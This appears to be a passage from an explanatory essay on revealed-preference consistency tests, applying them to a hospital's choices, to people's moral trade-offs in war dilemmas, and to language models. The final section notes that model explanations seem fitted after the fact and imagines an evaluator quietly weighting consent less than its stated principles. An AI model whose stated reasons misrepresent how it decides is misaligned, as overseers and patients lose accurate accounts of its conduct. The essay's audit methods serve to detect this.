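| First | 1 | 2 | 10 | (2, 4) | 8 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 13 | (6, 1) | 8 |

Neither choice looks odd on its own, but the two can't both come from a single value function that rises with benefit and with consent. Suppose v is such a function.

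1. In the first year, (6, 1) would have cost 8, which left enough to buy one more point of consent and get (6, 2).
2. The hospital bought (2, 4) instead, so v(2, 4) is at least v(6, 2), which is higher than v(6, 1).
3. In the second year, (2, 4) would have cost 8, which left enough for five more points of consent, or (2, 9).
4. The hospital bought (6, 1) instead, so v(6, 1) is at least v(2, 9), which is higher than v(2, 4).

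Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other whether or not the hospital adds its scores, and whatever weights it uses. The argument does assume that more of each good is better, since a function that valued everything equally would be compatible with any choices. It also assumes that the function stayed the same. If the hospital learned in between that its consent forms were defective, it may have had good reason to change its priorities.

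The general rule is the generalized axiom of revealed preference. A choice reveals that the chosen bundle is at least as good as every bundle within the budget, and better than any bundle that would have left money unspent. If a chain of choices reveals X to be at least as good as Y, the axiom forbids any choice that reveals Y to be better than X.

Chains of choices matter because a set of choices can be inconsistent even when every two of them are compatible. Suppose the hospital now has a budget of 11 to spend on points of benefit, fairness and consent, and it considers three options: L (4, 1, 0), M (1, 0, 4) and N (0, 4, 1).

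| Prices (benefit, fairness, consent) | Cost of L | Cost of M | Cost of N | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 | 11 | 6 | 13 | L |
| 3, 1, 2 | 13 | 11 | 6 | M |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 13 | 11 | N |

The hospital chose L when it could have had M, M when it could have had N, and N when it could have had L. No two of these choices conflict, because the hospital never had all three options within its budget at once, but the three choices together form a cycle.

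*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the history of these tests. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed a version for pairs of choices in 1938, and Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains in 1950. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices satisfies the generalized axiom if and only if some well-behaved value function could have produced it. Hal Varian worked out practical testing procedures in 1982. Afriat's theorem makes the test useful to an auditor because she can check whether such a function exists without first guessing what it is.

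Few real choosers satisfy the axiom over many choices, so economists also measure how badly choosers violate it. One common index measures how far we would have to shrink every budget to remove the contradictions. In the two-year example, (6, 1) cost 8 out of the first year's budget of 10. If we shrink each budget to just under 80% of its size, (6, 1) is no longer affordable in the first year and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 0.8, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

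### People who compromise

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues used this axiom to test people's moral judgements. They asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war it is certain to win. If it fights only with conventional weapons, six million conscripted soldiers will die. If it kills four million civilians by bombing, the enemy will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. It can also bomb fewer civilians, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills.

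Most research on moral dilemmas permits only the two extremes. In this study participants could also compromise, and 71% did so at least once. The researchers varied the trade-off, measured as the number of soldiers saved per civilian, from 1.17 to 7 across 21 scenarios. Each participant answered the series twice, each time with different facts about who had supported the war or volunteered to fight.

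When neither the soldiers nor the civilians were willing participants, 71% of people never violated the axiom. The figure was 77% when the civilians supported the war and 78% when the soldiers were volunteers. In each version, 94% violated it at most seven times out of a possible 152.

To check that the test was not too easy, Guzmán and colleagues compared these figures with results from simulated choosers. Those that answered at random made a median of 61 violations. Another group copied the answer of a randomly chosen participant in each scenario, so their answers varied with the trade-off as people's did on average but did not come from a single set of preferences. This group made a median of 45 violations.

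Anyone who always spares every civilian, or always saves every soldier, passes the test automatically, and 367 participants gave the same extreme answer throughout. The answers of people who compromised are therefore better evidence about consistency. Between 58% and 64% of these people had no violations, depending on the version.

Many participants also changed their judgements when the facts about willingness changed. Participants gave civilians an average weight of 0.49 if the civilians supported the war, 0.61 if nobody was willing, and 0.80 if the soldiers had volunteered. Of the people whose answers changed, 49% had no consistency violations in either version and 86% had at most seven in each. It is also reasonable to think that volunteering for a war makes a moral difference. An auditor should test for consistency only among cases that share the same morally relevant facts, because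 an auditor who pooled these answers might find contradictions and wrongly conclude that people were confused.

### The dispute over how people do it

Guzmán and colleagues concluded that the mind has a system that builds a value function for each dilemma and picks the best available option, without conscious reasoning. They presented this as a refutation of the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which people feel an emotional alarm against harming others and use slower reasoning to add up the consequences. Greene and Fiery Cushman had suggested that people can't weigh this alarm against anything else, in which case nobody would judge a compromise to be right.

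In a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment* (2023), Greene answered that his theory doesn't deny that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues responded in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that this misses their main finding, which is that people's compromises are consistent with each other. They accept that the dual-process theory can allow people to respond to the number of lives at stake, but their simulated choosers did that too and still made many inconsistent choices. Greene had also cited a version of the theory in which the mind combines the aversion to harm with the count of lives. Cosmides and colleagues object that this version doesn't specify how many civilians people would think it right to sacrifice.

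I think the reply succeeds against Greene's letter, because permitting compromises is not the same as predicting consistent ones. But two other claims in the original study seem too strong: that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises, and that deliberate reasoning couldn't either, because people would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. Suppose someone always goes halfway, sparing half the civilians and saving half the soldiers. With a straight-line trade-off, the product of civilians spared and soldiers saved is highest at the halfway point. Apart from rounding and scenarios with no middle option, her choices would therefore satisfy the axiom, and she would only have to remember the rule.

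This rule doesn't explain the results as a whole, since people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers. But it shows that we can't use the axiom to identify the process behind a set of choices. From Afriat's theorem, we can conclude only that the choices look as if they came from a value function. This is usually enough for an auditor, who wants to know whether the verdicts are consistent.

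### Language models under the same test

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) applied a similar test to 39 models available in October 2024. Each model first freely rated its agreement with five statements on a scale from 0 to 5. One statement was that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent if society benefits significantly. In each of the next 160 rounds, the model had to choose one of 100 sets of answers that all satisfied a budget-like constraint. In some rounds, for example, one more point of agreement with the first statement meant two fewer points of agreement with the others.

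None of the 39 models satisfied the axiom exactly, but that was too much to expect, partly because the 100 sets might not include the answers a consistent model would have chosen. Seror therefore compared each model's score on the budget-shrinking index with the scores of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same sets. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the random choosers scored at least as well. Seven models passed, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

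Seven of the 39 models passed. If all of them had answered at random, about two would have passed, so some of the models probably did have a pattern in their answers. But the other 32 did not do significantly better than chance, and some of them chose the first option in every round. One of the seven was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, which is a reason not to read a pass as a sign of moral sophistication.

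Another reason for caution is that, among the models that passed, the estimated ideal answers to the five statements were all between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. A model that always picked the set of answers nearest the middle would maximise a valid value function but take almost no position on the statements. Seror also warns that consistent answers may only imitate the moral language in a model's training data. Research on choices doesn't need to settle that question. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), for instance, uses "preference" only descriptively and takes no position on whether models have experiences.

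*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that in tests of this kind, language models look rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others. The studies by Seror, van Nuenen, and Nokhiz and colleagues do not cover the most capable models of 2026. Their percentages apply only to the models and prompts they tested, so a hospital that wanted to use a newer model would have to run the tests again.

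### Why matching verdicts is not enough

An evaluator can match the verdicts of people we trust on every test case and still use different criteria. With weights of 0.5 on benefit and 0.25 each on fairness and consent, the hospital's plans rank A, B, C, and an evaluator that considers only benefit gives the same ranking. Both evaluators are consistent, so both would pass every test in this section. But if we add a plan that scores 9.1 on benefit and 0 on fairness and consent, the weighted sum ranks it last, with a score of 4.55, while the benefit-only evaluator ranks it first.

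The auditor could have caught this by choosing cases that separate benefit from consent. She could have held benefit fixed, lowered the consent score one point at a time, and checked whether the verdict ever changed. A large collection of ordinary cases may never separate them, because plans that do well on one consideration often do well on the others.

Asking the evaluator for its reasons is a less reliable check. In van Nuenen's study, the models' explanations changed along with their verdicts, and the models gave more confident explanations for third-person stories than for the originals. Models that showed their reasoning more often showed signs of rechecking a conclusion in dilemmas where the verdict was unstable. The study treats the explanations as justifications fitted to a verdict, not as evidence of how the model reached it.

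Testers can still compare an evaluator's choices with its stated principles. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, here the principles a model endorses in general terms, and revealed preferences, the pattern of its decisions in concrete cases. The hospital's published weights imply that one point of benefit makes up for a loss of two points of consent. Its evaluator should therefore accept a loss of 1.5 points of consent for a gain of one point of benefit, and refuse a loss of 2.5. If it accepts both, it may be consistently giving consent less weight than the hospital told its patients it would.
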